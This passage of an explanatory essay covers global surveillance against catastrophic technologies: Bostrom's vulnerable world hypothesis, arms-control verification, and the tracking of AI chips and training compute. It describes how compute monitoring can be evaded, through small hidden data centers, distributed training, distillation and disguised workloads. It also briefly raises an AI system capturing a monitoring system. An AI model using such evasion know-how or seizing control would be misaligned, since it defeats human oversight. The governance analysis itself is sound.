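# Global monitoring against catastrophic technologies and the risk of centralized control

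## The case for monitoring everyone, and the danger it carries

Global monitoring against catastrophic technologies is a proposal to watch people, laboratories, weapons or computing hardware worldwide, closely enough to detect preparations for mass destruction in time to stop them. Its supporters have in mind an offense-dominant world, where attacking is much easier or cheaper than defending. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The main objection is that the operator, meaning whoever controls the system in practice regardless of its charter, might gain irreversible power over everyone else by being able to see everything. A permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be the kind of catastrophe that monitoring is meant to prevent.

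### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some gray (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care, and he imagines a different history of the atomic bomb to show what bad luck would have looked like.

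In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard and expensive to make, which is a large part of why only a handful of states have ever had a bomb. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

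Szilard could ask his colleagues to stop publishing, but few would listen without a reason, and giving the reason would spread the secret. If he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outright, university departments would close, and some of the expelled physicists would guess why. Scientists in other countries would make the same discovery on their own. Once the secret was out, governments could try to seize the ingredients, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Nihilists and extortionists would destroy cities, and so would a few people who only wanted to see what would happen. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, states would survive by punishing possession of banned materials, perhaps with execution on the spot, and by paying informers, raiding homes and watching digital traffic around the clock.

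The story includes no defense against such an attack. An attacker needs common materials and a little knowledge, while the defender has to protect every city all the time. Nobody chose this imbalance, which follows from a fact about nature that no one could have known before doing the research.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological progress will at some point make civilization's devastation extremely likely, unless the world first climbs far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." He defines that condition by three features:

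1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
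3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts longer than a decade. As a share of population, a 15 percent death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, though well short of extinction. He sets the threshold there because he thinks harm on this scale would already outweigh many reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be confident that it is false.

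### Destruction by individuals and first strikes by states

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably cause devastation with it. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield bomb, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not qualify. A technology that let the same five people spend that year making a pathogen that could kill billions in a single release would qualify.

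The argument depends more on numbers than on how wicked people are. Suppose a million people have the means and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent in the first year and over 99 percent within five. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Advanced AI might give more people the means. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is that it will confer raw power and lower the barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the system itself escapes control.

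In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, typically states, can cause devastation and have incentives to do so, even without unusual motives. By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability. Enough of their weapons, many of them on submarines, would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker, so striking first gained little. In his "safe first strike" example, Bostrom again imagines a different history, in which submarines were easy to track, a nuclear blast could wreck other warheads from much farther away, and missile launches were very hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and would survive, or believe it would survive, more or less intact. Each government would know that the other had worked this out, so they could start a war out of fear even if neither wanted one.

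Two other types of vulnerability in Bostrom's typology are less relevant to monitoring, because most cases involve little secret preparation. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident.

### Why policing, and why world governance

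Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out other approaches as insufficient. A general halt to technological development would require stopping almost all inventive activity, which he considers unrealistic and, if achieved, an existential catastrophe in itself. He favors selective restraint, such as discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, but it cannot cover dangers that nobody has foreseen. Secrecy fails for the same reasons that Szilard's attempt at it did, and controlling materials doesn't work when they are common household items.

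Changing people's motives would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows in advance how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a new technology; the number might be one, or many thousands. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of people willing to attack lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, when the possible thresholds span several. Bostrom suggests that this would cut Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Deterrence works no better against people who accept their own destruction.

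Preventive policing is the remaining option for Type-1 threats. States would have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment could deter.

Perfect control inside a country's borders does not prevent a first strike, because the state itself is the attacker. Such control may even make matters worse, since, as Bostrom points out, the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's strong grip on its population through taxation, conscription and propaganda. He therefore proposes global governance for Type-2a threats, through an institution able to forbid every state to use the weapon, order existing arsenals dismantled, and inspect as intrusively as necessary to ensure that nobody rebuilds them. He allows that the institution might keep some nuclear weapons as a buffer against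 a state that tried to break out.

Some threats would require both remedies. If one person could release a pathogen that would kill billions, every state would have to police its laboratories and citizens with near-perfect reliability. A single state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would leave the rest of the world exposed. Bostrom compares such a state, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Making it comply would require a world authority that can compel governments to watch their own people, which goes well beyond either remedy alone.

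### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. (The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one unseen guard could watch every cell.) Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras facing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's activity in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

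When the software flags something suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station," where a "freedom officer" watches, listens and decides on a response. The officer may ask the wearer through an audio link for an explanation or a better view, or may send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who persists after repeated warnings can face arrest or other penalties. People may remove the tag only where other sensors provide the same monitoring, as they do in most indoor spaces and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI systems and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. He thinks such a system may soon be affordable, at less than 1 percent of world economic output.

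The oversight in this sketch applies to the officers who review the feeds. The sketch leaves open who decides which activities the software should flag, who appoints the overseers, and who can rewrite the rules. An operator would hold those powers. A dishonest operator could do more damage than an officer who blackmails a neighbor, for example by redefining suspicious activity to include organizing an opposition party. Every officer might then carry out the new rules faithfully.

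### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

The Panopticon combines three activities that arms control has often kept separate. Monitoring is collecting information about what people, organizations or states are doing, for any purpose. Verification is monitoring used to check whether a party keeps an agreed rule. Enforcement is stopping or punishing a violation. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, makes the same distinctions, but treats monitoring only as the means of gathering information for verification. That narrower sense suits treaties between consenting states, but not a system whose wearers haven't agreed to any rules.

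The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow show that monitoring can be largely separate from enforcement. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how each side observed the other with its own satellites, and later through data exchanges and on-site inspections as well, then judged for itself whether the other was complying. The treaties set up joint commissions where the two sides could raise complaints, but no independent organization to collect data, settle disputes or enforce the terms.

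In the early 1980s the United States detected a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty limiting missile defenses did not allow one. It raised the matter in the treaty's joint commission and in public, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. The United States later said that a Russian cruise missile broke the treaty on intermediate-range weapons, and that dispute ended without agreement. When such talks failed, either side could leave the treaty as a last resort.

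So states can monitor each other for decades without giving anyone the power to compel them. But it is doubtful how far this record applies to a Type-2a world. Podvig and Woolf observe that several of these treaties did little to change the forces the two countries would have built anyway, and that the nuclear balance could probably have withstood some cheating. If a first strike were safe, the balance would lose that tolerance for cheating, since one hidden violation could decide a war.

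Individuals pose an even harder problem. UNIDIR's handbook warns that verification cannot substitute for enforcement and can do little to deter a party that does not care about getting caught. The warning concerns states, but it closely fits the apocalyptic residual too. Detecting such people helps only if somebody can stop them before they attack, so the case for monitoring everyone is also a case for being able to stop anyone at short notice. This is why the Panopticon has police units and drones as well as cameras.

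### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom finds a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favor but that other reasons may outweigh. He writes that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He also says he will write "almost nothing about the potential downsides," partly because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. Several news outlets reported the paper as claiming that mass surveillance might be the only way to save humanity, which goes further than his conclusion.

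The reason he does offer supports a capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, and a capacity to resolve disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation. It does not directly support using the same machinery against ordinary crime or dissent. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of key biological materials and equipment, while recognizing that these cover only some of the possible threats.

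He is less reassuring about who would be in control. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if a single superpower became dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in an emergency. The hypothesis sets a standard for how well a system must work, but not for who may run it.

Bostrom returns to the dangers when he discusses timing. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, and a specific threat might give only hours or days of warning, so a society that waited for one could act too late. One answer is to build the capacity early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom concedes that this may make oppression more likely, and quotes a warning by Julian Sanchez about cameras installed in every home and switched on only by warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would still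 be there, and hard to dismantle, when someone less scrupulous took over. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism" and says that building the system creates a risk even if its builders never intend to use it for oppression. He adds that the risk might be worth accepting, and that a careful project begun in calm times could lower the danger of tyranny by preempting a worse project begun in a panic.

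Global governance has its own danger, which he calls a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, the regime might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Today people can compare a badly governed country with its neighbors.

### The argument as a chain

The worry about monitoring can be set out as a series of claims, each of which might turn out false:

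1. Some technology makes very broad monitoring necessary, because anything narrower would miss the preparations.
2. A system able to do that job gives its operator a large advantage over those it watches, perhaps a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.
3. The operator misuses that advantage, or else a faction, state, company or AI system captures the monitoring system, gaining control of it against its charter, and misuses it then.
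4. The misuse becomes permanent.
5. No available safeguard breaks the chain without also making the system useless against the original threat.

The first claim fails if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, or if a few well-chosen controls on laboratories, suppliers or weapons would be enough. The second claim does not automatically follow from the first. Washington and Moscow learned a great deal about each other's missiles without either gaining the power to dictate to the other. Much depends on whether the monitoring body also commands the police.

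*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance among the technologies that could lock in one group's values, but also notes that better surveillance could help catch bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup. A system that exposes people who are trying to seize power gives some protection against capture, but much less if those people already run the system.

The stakes depend most on whether centralized control would lead to lock-in, a situation that is extremely hard to reverse, possibly for good. The political form most likely to produce lock-in is a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton need not be a tyranny, and a democratic world republic could be one.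 But an institution that can disarm every state and stop any of them from rearming is already close to being a singleton, so creating one to prevent first strikes moves the world in that direction, whatever its founders intend. Bostrom summarizes the risk as "all the eggs are in one basket," and he thinks surveillance could help make a singleton perpetually stable.

A disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity, the threshold for devastation, would be worse than anything on record, but the survivors could still rebuild. Bostrom counts the permanent blighting of humanity's future as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, and a locked-in tyranny might well qualify. A monitoring system could therefore cause a worse disaster than the one it prevented. For that to happen, claims 2, 3 and 4 would all have to hold. If each had an even chance, given the claims before it, the chance of permanent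 misuse would be one in eight. A safeguard that made any one of the three much less likely would make permanent misuse much less likely too.

Bostrom suggests some safeguards. Several independent parties might have to consent before the system could operate. Structured transparency, in which each party learns only what its legitimate task requires, might limit what any of them could do with the results. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and resists subversion to some degree, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. He also notes that even a system that worked as designed and stayed uncorrupted might inspire other governments to build their own without the same democratic safeguards.

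## How much would have to be watched

The case for monitoring everyone depends on the technology, because narrower monitoring would miss the preparations for some attacks but not others. Bostrom argues that whether police could intercept an attacker depends on how long the technology takes to deploy, how observable the steps are, and whether observers can tell them from behavior that nobody wants to prohibit. How common the ingredients are also matters. A weapon that takes years to build in a large, unusual facility gives inspectors time and a place to look. In Bostrom's most extreme example, anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. A camera in every kitchen would then help only if police could get there before the bomb was finished.

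### Silos, laboratories and data centers

How much would have to be watched depends largely on two properties of a technology, its distinguishability and its integration. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and asked why arms control worked for some and not for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, on whether weapons and civilian products share a development process, on where each is deployed, and on how quickly one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, inspectors must look more closely. Governments are less willing to let them when integration is high, because an inspector who comes to check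 one thing will see many others.

Long-range missiles show that demands for inspection can fall when a weapon becomes easier to recognize. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections of both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the late 1960s missiles were going into hardened silos at isolated sites, while space rockets grew larger and still left from well-known launch centers. In the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped asking for inspections. Other scholars credit better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the growing difference between missiles and space rockets had its own effect.

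Nuclear material is harder to judge from outside, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other activities, so states have accepted intrusive inspections of a small number of sites.

Biology lacks both advantages. Some lethal agents are microscopic and have peaceful uses, and many industries now use biotechnology, so an inspector would have to learn what people are doing inside many ordinary-looking laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology since 1953 in the "dead zone," along with drones and cyber weapons. Technologies in this zone are highly integrated, and their military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Of the five technologies in the zone, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had major verification problems.

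They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may be deep in its code. That forecast concerns limits on military uses, whereas most proposals for controlling advanced AI would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model, whatever the purpose. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips, which leave physical traces. A very large data center is almost as conspicuous from outside as a missile silo, but the activity inside is about as hard to judge as work in a biological laboratory.

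Unlike a missile silo, a computing facility can be small enough to blend in with ordinary buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates what each detection method could find. It measures facility size in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container and uses as much electricity as millions of other commercial customers each do. One satellite-image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Detection therefore gets much harder somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents, though that threshold rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may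 do better. Even a site with 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out completely if its owner is hiding it.

### From guarded materials to watched people

Monitoring can be arranged by scope, from a few sites to the whole population.

| What the operator watches | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Key materials and facilities | Uranium plants, high-risk biological laboratories | Weapons made from common ingredients |
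| Specialized equipment | AI chips, machines that synthesize DNA | Work that needs little equipment, or equipment already in private hands |
| People with rare skills | Laboratory staff, AI researchers | Outsiders who can follow instructions |
| Everyone | Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon | Attacks too quick to interrupt, and attacks by the operator |

Policy can sometimes reduce how much has to be watched. Bostrom suggests that instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine, governments could have a small number of closely monitored companies provide synthesis as a service. Customers could still get DNA, and inspectors would have only a few sites to visit.

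The supply of AI chips is already concentrated in this way. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. They judge that tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building is feasible today.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner reports one estimate that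 smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

### What proposals for verifying AI rules would observe

Proposals from the past two years differ in detail but call for monitoring much the same things: where chips are, what they are doing, and what the people around them know.

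An inspector can check a chip's location in person, or trusted servers can send the chip a signal and time the reply, which shows the farthest away it could be. The center's researchers compared five types of method, and Tavenner reports that only physical inspection and signal timing met all their criteria. Across more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks of some kind.

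*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Covert sites are hard to find, and developers may learn to train one model across many sites, so that no single site looks important.

Knowing a chip's location says little about its use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

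- security features built into the chip, which log its activity;
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals, so that a verifier can check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

The human layers could start soon because they need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers could be more precise, but most aren't ready. One much-discussed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-resistant component that could be used to prove how an AI chip is being used or to enforce rules on its use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that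 the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters that count a chip's operations might take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread.

Power, network and processor readings are easier to collect and are available now. Software has used them to recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Ansari also notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use.

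In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) group the options into oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and say the options vary in maturity. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found broad agreement on methods. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include satellite surveillance, but only two would monitor where AI researchers work.

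There is much less agreement on where to set the limit. Four of the eight would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, which varies from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² operations, and would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each managed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴.

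A limit that low covers university departments and small firms as well as the giant technology companies. Baker and colleagues set their limit much higher, at thousands of high-end chips running for months. They exclude smaller uses partly because checking them could mean intruding on consumer hardware, and they count the exclusion as protection against government overreach. They also concede that an advanced AI system may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous.

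### When large data centers stop tracking danger

Counting chips in large data centers works only as long as dangerous AI needs large data centers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes several ways that could change. One is better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, on the estimates it cites. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today. At the slow rate, after about two years it would take 10,000, roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably reveal, and after a little over six years it would take 100. At the fast rate, the same declines would take about seven months and 20 months.

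Monitoring would also have to cover models after they are trained. Barnett observes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once such a model exists, proving that every copy has been destroyed may be impossible, since the weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. Developers can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole in training limits, and warns that rules based on how much computing a model uses to answer would erode in the same way.

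The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another route, distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it spreads abilities using few resources. *Small models, big threats* (2026) documents abilities moving from large systems into models small enough to run on consumer devices, and argues that this complicates safety rules built around high-compute models.

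Experts disagree even now about how good a proxy training computation is. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers defend computation thresholds, others reject them as poor measures of risk, and others want them only in combination with more direct measures. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few big data centers, so the evidence above suggests that they are a reasonable place to look for the first appearance of a new ability, but a poor place to look for the same ability a few years later.

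As the proxy weakens, monitoring has to expand. Barnett considers monitoring smaller clusters, asking internet providers to look for traffic from distributed training, restricting research on better algorithms, and tracking and interviewing researchers. He thinks control through computing would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An authority that still wanted to prevent such training would then have to watch people. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, so that dangerous models never exist and the more intrusive measures never become necessary. A civil libertarian could accept that reasoning and still worry that a monitoring system justified by big data centers has a built-in reason to grow.

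### The price of watching everyone

Cost does not clearly rule out the far end of the range. Bostrom puts it at less than 1 percent of world output, assuming that monitoring one person for a year costs about $140. For 8 billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year. At market exchange rates, world output was roughly $88 trillion in 2019, when Bostrom's paper appeared, so the share would have been about 1.2 percent with that year's smaller population. World output has since passed roughly $115 trillion, partly through inflation, and $1.12 trillion is now just under 1 percent of it. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world output was about $130 trillion in 2019 and is now around $200 trillion, so the share falls from about 0.8 percent to 0.6 percent. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of equipment bought at world prices, while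 purchasing-power parity is better for estimating the wages of local officers.

The arithmetic roughly works, but it assumes a cost of $140 per person per year, which would be hard to achieve. That is 1.6 cents per person per hour to cover the device, transmission, storage, analysis and staff. Even if all of it went to analysis, and software examined just one picture per second, a dollar would have to pay for about 225,000 pictures. Cheap filters could discard most of them, such as those taken while the wearer is asleep.

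Text is much cheaper to analyze. A person who speaks and writes 20,000 words a day produces about 7 million a year, so at a dollar per million words the analysis would cost $7, plus the cost of transcribing the speech. Governments could probably afford to monitor everyone's words well before they could afford to monitor what everyone does with their hands. Monitoring words would reveal a lot about people's political opinions but little about what someone who works alone and tells no one is doing with glass, metal and a battery.

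### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

Accuracy is a harder constraint than money. Bostrom's figure of one person in a million would mean 8,000 plotters worldwide. Suppose a system flags 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

- Plotters flagged: 0.99 × 8,000 = 7,920.
- Innocent people flagged: 0.001 × about 8 billion = about 8 million.
- Innocent people per plotter: 8 million ÷ 7,920 = about 1,010.

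The system correctly clears 99.9 percent of innocent people, yet a person on its list has only about one chance in a thousand of being a plotter, and 80 plotters remain free. If each could destroy a city, the operator would be under pressure to make the system more sensitive, which would normally add more innocent people to the list.

Bostrom expects that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The system in this example would flag ten times that many innocent people per plotter, so its false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.01 percent to meet even that standard.

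A second check would greatly reduce the share of innocent people among those flagged. If human reviewers cleared 99 percent of the innocent people and kept 99 percent of the plotters, about ten innocent people would remain for each plotter. This assumes the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, which is doubtful because a chemistry student who looks suspicious to the software may also look suspicious to the reviewers. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system reassesses people. An error rate of 0.1 percent per day would produce 8 million false alarms daily. Spending an hour on each would occupy a million officers working eight-hour shifts. If the errors fell at random, nearly a third of all innocent people would be flagged at least once a year.

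The operator has a great deal of discretion in setting the sensitivity, choosing which of the 8 million people on the list to investigate first, and deciding what happens to those whom the investigation neither clears nor convicts. Their scores make them all about equally suspect, so the operator will have to choose the order on other grounds. An opposition party with a million members would have about 1,000 of them on the list by chance alone. The operator could investigate those 1,000 first without forging anything. If an outside auditor then found that nearly all of them were innocent, that would not by itself show abuse, because the error rate predicts the same result.

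### Doubts about the premise

Some critics doubt that there are enough potential attackers to justify such monitoring. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not a given. The second point does not undermine the hypothesis, because Bostrom makes it conditional on development continuing. The first is stronger than it may seem, because rarer attackers make monitoring less accurate as well as less necessary. If the true figure were one person in 100 million, there would be 80 plotters rather than 8,000, and the same system would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter it caught. Monitoring would still have a purpose, since one attacker with a sufficiently lethal pathogen would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

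Others expect defenses to improve along with weapons. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that a well-known forecast of AI takeover lets the leading AI gain enormous destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable, but adds that for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, no protective technology may be possible. The disagreement is partly about timing, since a defense that arrives ten years after the weapon is a good reason not to make monitoring permanent but doesn't protect anyone in the meantime.

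The most practical alternative is to rely on targeted controls, such as licensing dangerous laboratories, screening DNA orders and tracking computer chips. Bostrom replies that these cover only some of the possible threats. He seems right that no set of targeted controls can be a general solution, but this does not show that a threat outside their reach exists. The catastrophic technologies he describes that could be made from household goods are all hypothetical so far.

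Bostrom's warning against waiting for a specific threat still applies. But if a monitoring system were built before anyone could describe the weapons it was meant to stop, its operator would have to write the list of forbidden acts later and could keep adding to it.

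## What inspectors learn beyond compliance

Monitoring can give its operator power even if the list of forbidden acts never grows. An inspector who honestly checks one narrow rule also gains collateral information, meaning anything learned beyond whether the rule was kept. Someone who visits a base to look for banned missiles also sees the guards, the roads and the missiles that the treaty allows. These details may be just what an enemy wants to know. This creates a transparency–security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose the inspected party to attack or coercion.

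Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. The usual explanation is that states fear other states will cheat in secret, but that doesn't explain why states so seldom ease this fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

### A bargain between two states

Their model has two states, A, which might monitor, and B, which might arm. They bargain over a disputed stake worth 1 in each period, and the game can go on indefinitely. Each period runs as follows:

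1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers a division of the stake.
2. B chooses to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming. If the investment succeeds, everyone sees at once that B is newly armed, and from then on the two sides only bargain. If it fails, B can try again.
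4. After a failed attempt, A may or may not detect that B tried. Openness raises the chance. A never gets a false alarm.

"Conflict" covers any costly action A might take to preserve its relative power, including invasion, air strikes, sanctions, support for a coup, or an arms race.

Without a deal, B stays closed to inspectors and invests in arms whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or fights. Both outcomes waste part of the stake. In a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it a larger share of the stake in return. Under a closed deal, A relies on what it can learn by itself through spies, satellites and intercepted messages. An open deal adds inspectors, or other access that only B can grant.

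Either kind of deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B doesn't find it worth trying. An open deal must also meet a security requirement. Inspections must not strengthen A so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its side of the bargain. For an open deal, the two conditions are:

Transparency: δ[λ + τ_o(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B]

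Security: 1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The last column of this table gives invented numbers for a worked case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's | 0.9 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Value of the whole stake over all periods | 10 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment succeeds | 0.3 |
| k | Cost to B of investing for one period | 0.05 |
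| τ_o | Chance that A detects a failed attempt when B is open | Varies |
| W_n^B | B's value from conflict once it is newly armed | 8 |
| V_c^A, V_c^B | Each side's value if there is no deal and B is closed | 4.5, 2.5 |
| W_o^A, W_o^B | Each side's value from conflict while B is open and not newly armed | 4.5 + aτ_o, 2.5 − aτ_o |
| V_p^A, V_p^B | Each side's value once A punishes B for cheating. A fights while B is open if W_o^A exceeds V_c^A, and otherwise goes back to having no deal | Same as the row above |
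| S | The surplus from a deal, 1/(1 − δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B | 3 |

The right side of the transparency condition is B's temptation to cheat. Investing costs k and has a chance λ of lifting B from its punishment value to the much better position of a newly armed state. The left side is the surplus B risks. B loses it if the investment succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and A detects it. The condition for a closed deal is the same, except that A's unaided chance of detection, τ_c, replaces τ_o, and punishment always means a return to no deal.

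The security condition depends on what each side could get by walking away. A could attack while B is still open, and B could expel the inspectors and arm as fast as possible. If these two options together are worth more than the whole stake, no division of the stake will keep both sides in the deal.

### A worked case

In the table, *a* measures how much inspections reveal. Each unit of detection moves *a* units of conflict value from B to A. Suppose A can detect nothing from outside, so τ_c is zero.

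With these numbers, A and B fight if they have no deal. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* gives the condition for A to fight rather than let B arm. Peace would have to leave A with at least 4.5 and B with at least 5.7, or 10.2 in all, but arming would leave only about 9.9 to share. Fighting destroys 3 of the 10. A closed deal could save those 3, but it fails the transparency condition, because B would risk 0.81 by cheating and stand to gain 1.435.

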